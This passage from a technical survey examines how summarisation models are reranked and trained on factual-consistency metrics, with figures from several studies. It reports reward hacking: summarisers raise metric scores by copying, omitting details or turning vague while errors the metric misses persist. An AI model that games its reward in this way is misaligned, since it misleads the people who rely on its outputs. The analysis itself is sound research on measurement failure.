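Real checkers also tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems, each checked by eight language model judges. A judge chosen at random accepted a wrong answer 50.7% of the time. At least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases. If the judges had erred independently, this would have happened in about 15% of cases.

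For these maths problems, replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance rate by a relative 5.2% for wrong answers and 2.6% for correct ones. When acceptance of wrong answers grows by the larger factor, as it did here, a/s falls and extra verdicts lower the best accuracy the system can reach. But on difficult science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, which raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points. More judges can therefore help or harm, depending on whether most of them accept the typical wrong answer.

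Rajput and colleagues simulated four checkers with independent blind regions and rejected an answer if any checker objected. The share of wrong answers that got through fell from 76% to 40%. The expected share based only on the independence of the blind regions was about 24%, but the checkers also accepted some wrong answers outside those regions.

Combining different kinds of metric should work better than adding more of the same kind. *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization* (2024) filters a dataset with DAE, SummaC and ClozE (which is similar to the question-answering metrics), on the grounds that these kinds of metric differ in their sensitivity to different types of error. It discards any summary that scores below the threshold on any of the three. But neither DAE nor SummaC scores the links between summary sentences, so combining them does little to catch false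 links. Even metrics with different designs can agree on a mistake. All five entailment models that Falke and colleagues tested gave at least 96% to the sentence about the home "built for inspection".

### Choosing the highest of n scores

What a reranker gains depends on how well the metric orders the candidates for one source. A simple model treats the metric score M and the true consistency Q as normally distributed across those candidates. Measure both in standard deviations from the source's average, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

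Q = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) · ε

where ε is random variation that is independent of the metric and averages zero. Choosing the candidate with the highest M does nothing to ε on average, so the expected gain in consistency is

E[gain] = ρ · eₙ

Here eₙ is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values, which is 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. With an illustrative ρ of 0.3, reranking ten candidates raises consistency by 0.46 standard deviations, and reranking 100 raises it by 0.75, only 63% more.

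The selected summary's metric score rises by the full 1.54 or 2.51, regardless of ρ. Evaluating the result with the same metric used for selection therefore exaggerates the benefit, which is why Wan and colleagues saw large gains in metric scores but modest gains in human ratings.

The formula requires the correlation among candidates for the same source, which may be much lower than the correlation across a whole dataset. Some articles are easier to summarise than others, and a metric that gives higher scores on easy articles will correlate with human ratings even if it can't rank two summaries of the same article. Suppose differences between articles account for half the variance in both metric scores and consistency. If the article averages correlate at 0.6 and candidates for one article correlate at 0.1, the correlation over the whole dataset is 0.35. With 0.35, the formula predicts a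 gain of 0.54 standard deviations from ten candidates, but the real gain on the same scale is 0.11.

FRANK's partial correlations still compare summaries of different articles, so they don't solve this problem. For the software agents, Iyengar found that the checker scored a correct attempt above an incorrect one with probability 0.79 when the attempts could come from different problems, and 0.75 when they came from the same problem. That drop is small, but it could be different for summaries.

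Two datasets of corrected summaries give conflicting evidence on how well metrics rank summaries of the same source. In *Reference Matters* (2023), people corrected dialogue summaries, and none of the metrics tested scored the corrected versions significantly higher than the originals. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), people edited XSum summaries, and the average DAE score rose from 0.69 to 0.90. The types of error may explain part of the difference. In the XSum data, 58.8% of summaries added information absent from the article and 22.0% misinterpreted information in it, with 9.6% doing both. Most metrics detect the removal of invented content better than they detect other corrections.

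The model also assumes that the candidates vary independently, but beam search often produces near copies. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.94 between BART's two most probable summaries of an XSum article. Ten such candidates may offer little more choice than two or three independent ones. Random sampling gives more variety but lower scores. BART's average AlignScore on XSum was 61.9 for the top beam summary and 19.2 for a random sample, so reranking random samples would have to raise the score by about 43 points just to match the top beam summary.

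### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Reranking turns a consistency metric into a target, and the damage depends on whether the metric is only noisy or systematically misses certain kinds of error.

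The normal model describes a noisy metric, one that correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this case regressional Goodhart. It uses the term extremal Goodhart for cases where strong selection reaches unusual examples in which the correlation no longer holds. With normally distributed noise and a positive ρ, the selected summary is less consistent than its score suggests but still more consistent on average than a random candidate. A developer can correct the forecast by multiplying the score gain by ρ, but this doesn't change which candidate ranks first, because every score shrinks by the same factor.

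Selecting on a noisy metric is more dangerous when the noise includes rare, very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy. Goodhart's law has only a weak effect if ξ is normally distributed. But if ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than G, M and G are negatively correlated among the highest values of M.

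Most consistency scores have an upper limit, so this result doesn't apply to them exactly, but occasional severe overrating can have a similar effect. Suppose one candidate in 100 is wrong but gets a near-perfect score. The chance that a set contains at least one such candidate is 10% with ten candidates and 63% with 100. Adding candidates could then reduce accuracy.

A systematic blind spot changes the mix of errors even when the metric is perfect at everything else. In another invented example, half the candidates are correct, 40% have an out-of-article or relation error, and 10% have a discourse error. The metric always scores the 40% below the others but gives candidates with discourse errors the same scores as correct ones. For independent candidates, the results are:

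| Candidates per source | Outputs with any error | Outputs with a discourse error | Discourse share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 14% | 47% |
| 4 | 19% | 16% | 86% |
| 10 | 17% | 17% | over 99% |

Selection removes nearly two thirds of the errors, and almost all of the rest are ones the metric can't detect. Adding candidates can't bring the error rate below one in six, because at the top of the ranking there are only five correct summaries for every one with a discourse error. Iyengar derived the general result that, as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of picking the top-scoring one approaches the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range. That share can be low. On the science questions, the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and scoring models was right about 43% of the time, less often than answers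 accepted on a single judge's verdict.

The example assumes that discourse errors don't affect the score, but in practice a summary with such an error may score higher than a correct one. An entailment metric should score the copied sentences of the Everest summary close to 1, while a correct paraphrase might score 0.95, so a reranker would select the summary with the false link. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls the general mechanism causal Goodhart. If answer length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Selecting for copying could cause the same problem in summaries, since copied sentences are often accurate but don't necessarily belong together.

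*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, under certain assumptions, optimising a measure that includes only some of the features that matter can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad. A reranker is less exposed to this risk because it can choose only among summaries that the model has already generated.

Averaging several metrics reduces noise if their mistakes are independent, but it doesn't catch errors that all of them miss. Checking the selected summaries with the same metrics won't reveal those errors either. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this point about computer programs, which it selected with standard tests and evaluated with more extensive ones. If it had used the standard tests for both, it would not have detected the errors they missed.

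### Errors that every candidate shares

A reranker cannot remove an error that occurs in every candidate, and an average error rate doesn't show how often this happens. Llama-3-8B solved the maths problems in Iyengar's data 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A summariser with a low average error rate could likewise make the same mistake every time on a few difficult articles.

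Taking candidates from a second model helps only if that model succeeds where the first one fails. In the same data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual problems correlated at 0.80. Mixing the two models would have gained about five percentage points if their failures had been independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Summarisers trained on the same reference summaries may also share habits, such as adding background facts.

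Choosing by agreement, as ConSUM partly does, favours errors that most candidates share. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that, for many maths problems, only a small share of a model's 10,000 attempts were correct. In Iyengar's analysis of such data, Llama-3-8B's attempts included a correct answer for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote was right for only about 43%.

Soetedjo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing summaries by agreement can exploit the weaknesses of the metric that measures it, and say this risk is largely unexplored in summarisation. Their tuning results don't settle how much weight agreement should have. On XSum, the best weight was 0.25 when FENICE measured consistency with the source but 1 when FIZZ did. The metrics used to choose the weights also included MENLI, which itself measures agreement.

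### Evidence on the error mix

No study appears to have labelled error types in both an ordinary reranker's candidates and its outputs, so the predicted shift towards errors that the metric misses is only an inference from detection rates. Wan and colleagues found fewer major and slightly more minor errors after reranking, but those categories describe an error's severity rather than its type.

The experiment that created candidates by swapping names and numbers includes a count of errors by type. Among the summaries that were changed, invented content became much rarer and misused content became more common. The survival formula would predict a shift in this direction if the metric caught invented content better than misused content. But the replacements all came from the article, so the swapping alone could have produced the shift.

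Ye and colleagues trained summarisers on preferences derived from two metrics and had ChatGPT label the types of error in summaries from before and after training. Errors involving nouns, predicates and quantities mostly became less frequent. However, these results concern training rather than reranking, and ChatGPT may miss the same errors as the metrics. The summaries in both datasets are also one sentence long, so errors between sentences can hardly occur.

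FRANK could provide a first direct test, since it has labelled summaries from five systems for each CNN/DM article. A reranker could choose one of the five for each article, and the existing labels would show how the mix of errors changed. But wrong links between statements are rare in FRANK, so measuring a change in them would require many more labelled summaries.

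## What happens when a summariser is trained on the metric's scores?

Unlike reranking, training on a metric's scores changes the model's output probabilities, so it can produce summaries that were not among the original candidates. Some of these may be better than any candidate available to a reranker. Others may only score higher, because the model has learned to copy more, include less information, or add the empty phrases that raise some trained scorers' results. Goodhart's law therefore applies more strongly to training, because a metric that overrates one candidate misleads a reranker on only one article but can lead a model in training to repeat the same fault in other summaries.

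How far training can shift a model depends on the method. In ranking losses, distillation and most preference optimisation, the model learns from a fixed set of summaries that the metric scored beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the metric scores new summaries as the model writes them, so the model has many more chances to find a weakness in the metric. Using a consistency score as a reward is an older idea than most of the metrics described here. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* reports that Li and colleagues used an entailment score this way in 2018.

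### Learning to rank the candidates

Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, trained summarisers to give well-supported candidates a higher probability than poorly supported ones. For each XSum article, their method, EFactSum, collects 32 candidates, half of them from PEGASUS and half from models that earlier researchers had trained for consistency. FactCC sorts these into consistent and inconsistent. EFactSum keeps the consistent candidates with the highest ROUGE and the inconsistent ones with the lowest, six in all, and ranks them. The loss is

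L = L_ref + γ · Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + (j − i)λ), for j > i

L_ref is the usual loss on the human reference, and γ sets the weight of the ranking term. Sᵢ is the candidate in position i, and f is its length-adjusted log-probability under the summariser. The second term is zero only when every candidate is more probable than those ranked below it, by a margin that grows with the difference in rank.

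| Summariser | FactCC | DAE error | ROUGE-L | Words found in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, XSum | 24.33 | 0.426 | 39.26 | 73.5% |
| EFactSum, XSum | 30.48 | 0.417 | 39.45 | 72.0% |
| BART, CNN/DM | 49.07 | 0.049 | 39.41 | 99.1% |
| EFactSum, CNN/DM | 60.74 | 0.041 | 40.92 | 97.9% |

FactCC scores rose by 6 points on XSum and by more than 11 on CNN/DM, but Dixit and colleagues had also used FactCC to choose the training examples. They hadn't used DAE for this, so they take the improvement in DAE's scores as a sign that the training didn't exploit FactCC's biases. This is plausible on CNN/DM, where the error rate measured by DAE fell by 16%. On XSum, where FactCC agrees poorly with people, that rate fell by only 2%, so the summariser may mostly have learned to write what FactCC tends to accept. Nobody rated the summaries for consistency, and the study doesn't report types of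 error.

In one published example, PEGASUS wrote that Goldman Sachs would stop interviewing student applicants face to face, although the bank was keeping its second-round interviews in person. EFactSum wrote "Goldman Sachs is changing the way it hires students," which is correct but much less informative. In another story, arrivals on the Greek island of Lesbos had fallen from more than 5,000 migrants a day to four on one Monday, a drop of more than 99%. PEGASUS wrote that arrivals had halved in the past week, and EFactSum wrote that they had halved since the EU's deal with Turkey. EFactSum's version changed the period but kept the wrong figure. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't work on numerical consistency.

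Using ROUGE to choose the examples helped preserve content. When Dixit and colleagues left it out, the FactCC score on XSum was almost as high, at 29.83, but ROUGE-L fell to 38.34, below the original PEGASUS's score.

### Five rounds of distillation

To avoid the cost of reranking, Wan and colleagues trained a new summariser, the student, on the selected summaries. Its loss has two equal parts:

L = L(human reference) + L(selected summary)

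Each student can then generate candidates for the next round, where the reranker selects again and a new student is trained on the selected summaries. Wan and colleagues ran five rounds on XSum. Every student in the table generates summaries with greedy search, without reranking.

| Summariser | BS-Fact | DAE error | QuestEval | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 89.28 | 65.35 | 36.51 | 23.53 | 36.16 |
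| Round 1 | 89.80 | 58.78 | 37.46 | 23.52 | 36.59 |
| Round 2 | 90.16 | 54.01 | 38.10 | 23.14 | 35.95 |
| Round 3 | 90.48 | 50.66 | 38.86 | 22.77 | 35.09 |
| Round 4 | 90.81 | 47.83 | 39.64 | 24.49 | 34.32 |
| Round 5 | 91.11 | 45.85 | 40.39 | 25.52 | 33.60 |

The reranker appears, from its scores, to have used only BS-Fact. In that case, DAE and QuestEval serve as outside checks, and both improved in every round, while FactCC hardly changed. The table also shows how much more training can improve the scores than selection can. When Wan and colleagues reranked ten beam candidates by DAE, the error rate fell only to 50.82. The third student's rate was already slightly lower, although DAE was apparently not used in its training.

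Between the first and fifth rounds, ROUGE-L fell by three points, or 8%. Since most XSum references contain unsupported words, a summariser that stops inventing such details will overlap less with them even if its summaries get better. Human ratings of another method support this reading. Beam search with lookahead had a lower ROUGE-L than ordinary beam search on XSum, 35.27 against 37.11, yet it scored 17.7 for informativeness against 1.8. (The score is the percentage of times raters chose a system's summary as the most informative of five, minus the percentage of times they chose it as the least.)

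The fall in ROUGE could also come from summaries that leave out supported facts. Nobody rated the students' summaries, and the study doesn't report their types of error or how much they copied, so the ROUGE figures don't show which explanation is right. Calculating ROUGE only on articles whose references are fully supported could separate the two, because dropping invented content wouldn't lower the score on those articles.

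### Entailment as a reward

The best human evidence for training on a metric comes from reinforcement learning. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, started with T5 summarisers that had learned from XSum references. During further training, the model writes a summary y of an article x, and an entailment model with 11 billion parameters reads both in full and returns the probability that x entails y. The total reward is

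R(y) = (1 − α) · log P(entailed | x, y) − α · Σₜ log [π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)]

Here π(yₜ) is the probability that the model being trained gives to token t, and π₀(yₜ) is the probability under the original summariser. The second term is the penalty for drifting, which grows when the model writes text the original would rarely have written, and α sets the strength of this penalty.

The formula has a solution that makes the effect of α easier to see. If training found the best possible balance, the new probability of each summary would be proportional to

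π₀(y) · P(entailed | x, y)^((1 − α)/α)

Roit and colleagues tried α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, which give exponents of 9 and 4. If two summaries start out equally probable and have entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first ends up about 200 times as probable as the second with α = 0.1, and about 10 times with α = 0.2. If the entailment model gives a correct and an incorrect summary the same score, training leaves their relative probability unchanged. If it gives the incorrect one 0.99 and the correct one 0.95, training with α = 0.1 makes the incorrect one about 1.4 times as probable relative to the correct one. Real training only approximates this solution, but it can amplify a small preference for an incorrect summary.

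Three raters judged each system's summaries of 100 articles, answering yes or no to each question. The table shows results for the largest summariser, which also has 11 billion parameters. Q² is a question-answering metric that was not used in the training.

| Measure | Original | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the entailment model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Q² | 41.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
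| Raters: supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters: contains the important points | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| ROUGE-L | 37.6 | 37.3 | 34.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

With the weak penalty, the share of ratings that found the summary supported more than doubled, an increase far larger than the margin of error of about five points. When Roit and colleagues instead used the same entailment model to filter out training examples and retrained in the ordinary way, the share rose only to 31.3%. In the table, the summaries with the lowest ROUGE-L also had the highest rating for important points, which is further evidence against treating a fall in ROUGE as a loss of quality.

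Even so, the entailment model accepted nearly 95% of the final summaries, while people accepted only 57%. Training cut the share of summaries that people rejected from 72.7% to 43.4%, and the share that the entailment model rejected from 36.1% to 5.3%. The entailment model must therefore have accepted at least half of the summaries people rejected before training, and at least 88% of those they rejected afterwards. These bounds are approximate, because the raters judged 100 articles and the entailment figures cover the whole test set. The survival formula predicts this shift towards errors the reward can't detect.

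Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries that most raters found unsupported after training with the weak penalty. In 28, the fault was a small invention, usually a name, number, place or role that the article didn't contain. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, though the article never gave his job. Five contradicted the article and five contained major inventions. The entailment model had accepted most of the small inventions, and Roit and colleagues suspect that the model's background knowledge interfered. They didn't count the types of error before training, so these figures don't show how the mix changed.

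In 60 cases from the strong-penalty training, the entailment model's verdict flipped between one saved version of the summariser and the next, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of these, the new summary dropped a detail such as a time or place. In 13, it replaced a detail with something broader, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Another 16 made a different claim. One summary that dropped a detail was about two arrests after a boy's death at a water park. The later version no longer mentions suspicion of manslaughter, but it also changes the boy's age from three to four. At least one of those ages must be wrong, and the entailment model accepted the later version.

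Saying less is a reasonable way to avoid errors, as the higher ratings for important points show, but a summariser can cut too much. With the strong penalty and otherwise identical settings, the smallest summariser (220 million parameters) ended up writing summaries half as long as the references, while its entailment score kept rising. The two larger models changed their summary length only slightly.

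### Preference pairs from two weak metrics

Ye and colleagues also tried using metric scores directly as rewards, but the summarisers often lost their existing abilities unless both they and the metric were large. They switched to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only pairs of summaries and a label for the better one. In its standard form, the loss for a preferred summary y₊ and a rejected one y₋ is

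loss = −log s(β · [r(y₊) − r(y₋)]), where r(y) = log π(y) − log π₀(y)

The function s turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss depends only on the difference between the two summaries, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The freed probability then goes to summaries that the metric never scored.

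Ye and colleagues built each pair from the two most probable beam summaries of an article, or from the top beam summary and the greedy one. They scored each summary with SummaC-Conv and with SBERTScore, which measures how similar each summary sentence is to its closest source sentence. They kept a pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, which removed between 27% and 37% of pairs. The table gives the results on XSum before and after training. The last column is the share of comparisons in which ChatGPT chose the new summary as better overall.

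| Summariser | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L | New summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.2 | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |

Neither AlignScore nor FactCC was used to choose the pairs, so the gains don't come from scoring the summaries with the training metrics. But AlignScore works much like SummaC and may share some of its mistakes. The improvement was large for the two older models and small for the two newer ones. No people rated the summaries, and the counts of error types came from ChatGPT.

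ChatGPT usually preferred the summaries from before training, mainly because they contained more detail. This suggests that these models, too, learned to leave things out. The preference isn't evidence against the gain in consistency, because ChatGPT was instructed to choose the summary that better covered the important points, and to choose the more faithful one only if neither was good.

Using two metrics was safer than using one. Training Llama on pairs labelled by SBERTScore alone reduced its AlignScore on XSum from 86.1 to as low as 85.0, while the best result with both metrics and the agreement rule was 88.7. The rule raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five. It can't correct an error that both metrics miss, such as a false link between sentences in a longer summary.

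The pairs also worked better when the two summaries were nearly identical. BART reached 86.6 after training on its two top beam summaries, but only 72.0 when the second summary was a random sample. A random sample differs from the beam summary in style and content as well as accuracy, so the model learns less about accuracy from the pair. But pairs of similar summaries need careful labels. An earlier method that always preferred the beam summary to the greedy one brought BART's AlignScore down to 36.3.

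General human preferences cannot replace consistency labels. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, training on general preferences reduced BART's AlignScore from 84.9 to 73.1, while Ye and colleagues' method raised it to 94.2.

The tendency to say less also appears outside summarisation. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that the more factual of two answers is often the shorter one, because it leaves out the false statements, and that training with DPO therefore leads to much shorter answers. To counter this, the study limited the difference in length between the two answers to about 10% in each of its 3,700 training pairs. In dialogue summarisation, *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) says that combining factuality, narrative structure and what matters to each speaker in a single preference signal remains underexplored.

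### Does the gain come from copying?

A summariser can also raise its score by copying more from the source. The *FEQA* paper (2020) reported that errors are more frequent in more abstractive summary sentences. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) found that scores from FactCC, DAE and an entailment metric all rise with the amount of copying. They argued that a new method should have to beat an ordinary summariser that copies just as much.

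To make that comparison, they split the training examples into four groups by how many of the reference's words came from the source, and trained a separate BART model on each. People then judged 200 summaries from each model. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, the four models took 50%, 61%, 74% and 87% of their words from the source, and 72%, 80%, 87% and 89% of judgements, respectively, found their headlines faithful. Straight lines between these points, before rounding, form a control curve. The table's control column gives the faithfulness on this curve at each system's level of copying.

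| System | Words found in the source | Faithful | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation drops training examples that are unusually hard for the model to reproduce. DAE training, the only method here that learns from a consistency metric, ignores the reference tokens that DAE marks as inconsistent. Both made BART more faithful, but neither beat the control. On a second dataset, the how-to guides of WikiHow, only DAE training beat the control.

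Ladhak and colleagues' Gigaword figures don't quite support their conclusion that the improvements come mainly from copying. The control curve is nearly flat at that level of copying, so the extra copying accounts for less than one point of the three or four that each method gained. Most of the gain comes from catching up with the control, which ordinary BART falls well short of. A fairer conclusion is that neither method did better than training on less abstractive references. With 200 summaries per system, sampling error is around two points, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

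Their proposed selector takes one summary from each of the four control models, scores them with a version of FactCC retrained on human judgements, and outputs the most abstractive one that passes a threshold. Its summaries copied much less than ordinary BART's and were about as faithful. When human judgements replaced FactCC, the share of faithful summaries rose to 98% with equally little copying. Accurate abstractive summaries were therefore usually available, and the metric limited how often the selector chose them.

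The objection doesn't apply equally to the other studies. EFactSum copied slightly less than the models it started from, so copying can't explain its higher FactCC scores. The share of words taken from the article rose by six points in Roit and colleagues' summariser, but some increase is unavoidable when a model stops inventing names, and the copied passages remained very short. Even on the steepest part of the Gigaword curve, six more points of copying would raise faithfulness by only four or five points, whereas raters found a gain of 29. The curve for XSum may be different, but copying is unlikely to explain most of a gain that large. No measure of copying is available for the distilled summarisers or those trained with DPO, and BS-Fact in particular rewards closeness to the source's words.

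The reward can also include a direct measure of abstraction, such as the MINT score that Wan and colleagues added to the lookahead score, or a measure of content, such as ROUGE in EFactSum. The drawback of ROUGE is that a summary also scores higher for repeating reference details that the source doesn't support.

None of these controls would detect a summariser that improves by becoming vague. The sentence about Goldman Sachs changing how it hires students copies little and contains no error, so it would do well in a comparison between systems that copy the same amount. Ruling out this kind of gain would require comparing systems that make equally specific claims, for instance by counting the supported facts in each summary as well as the unsupported ones.
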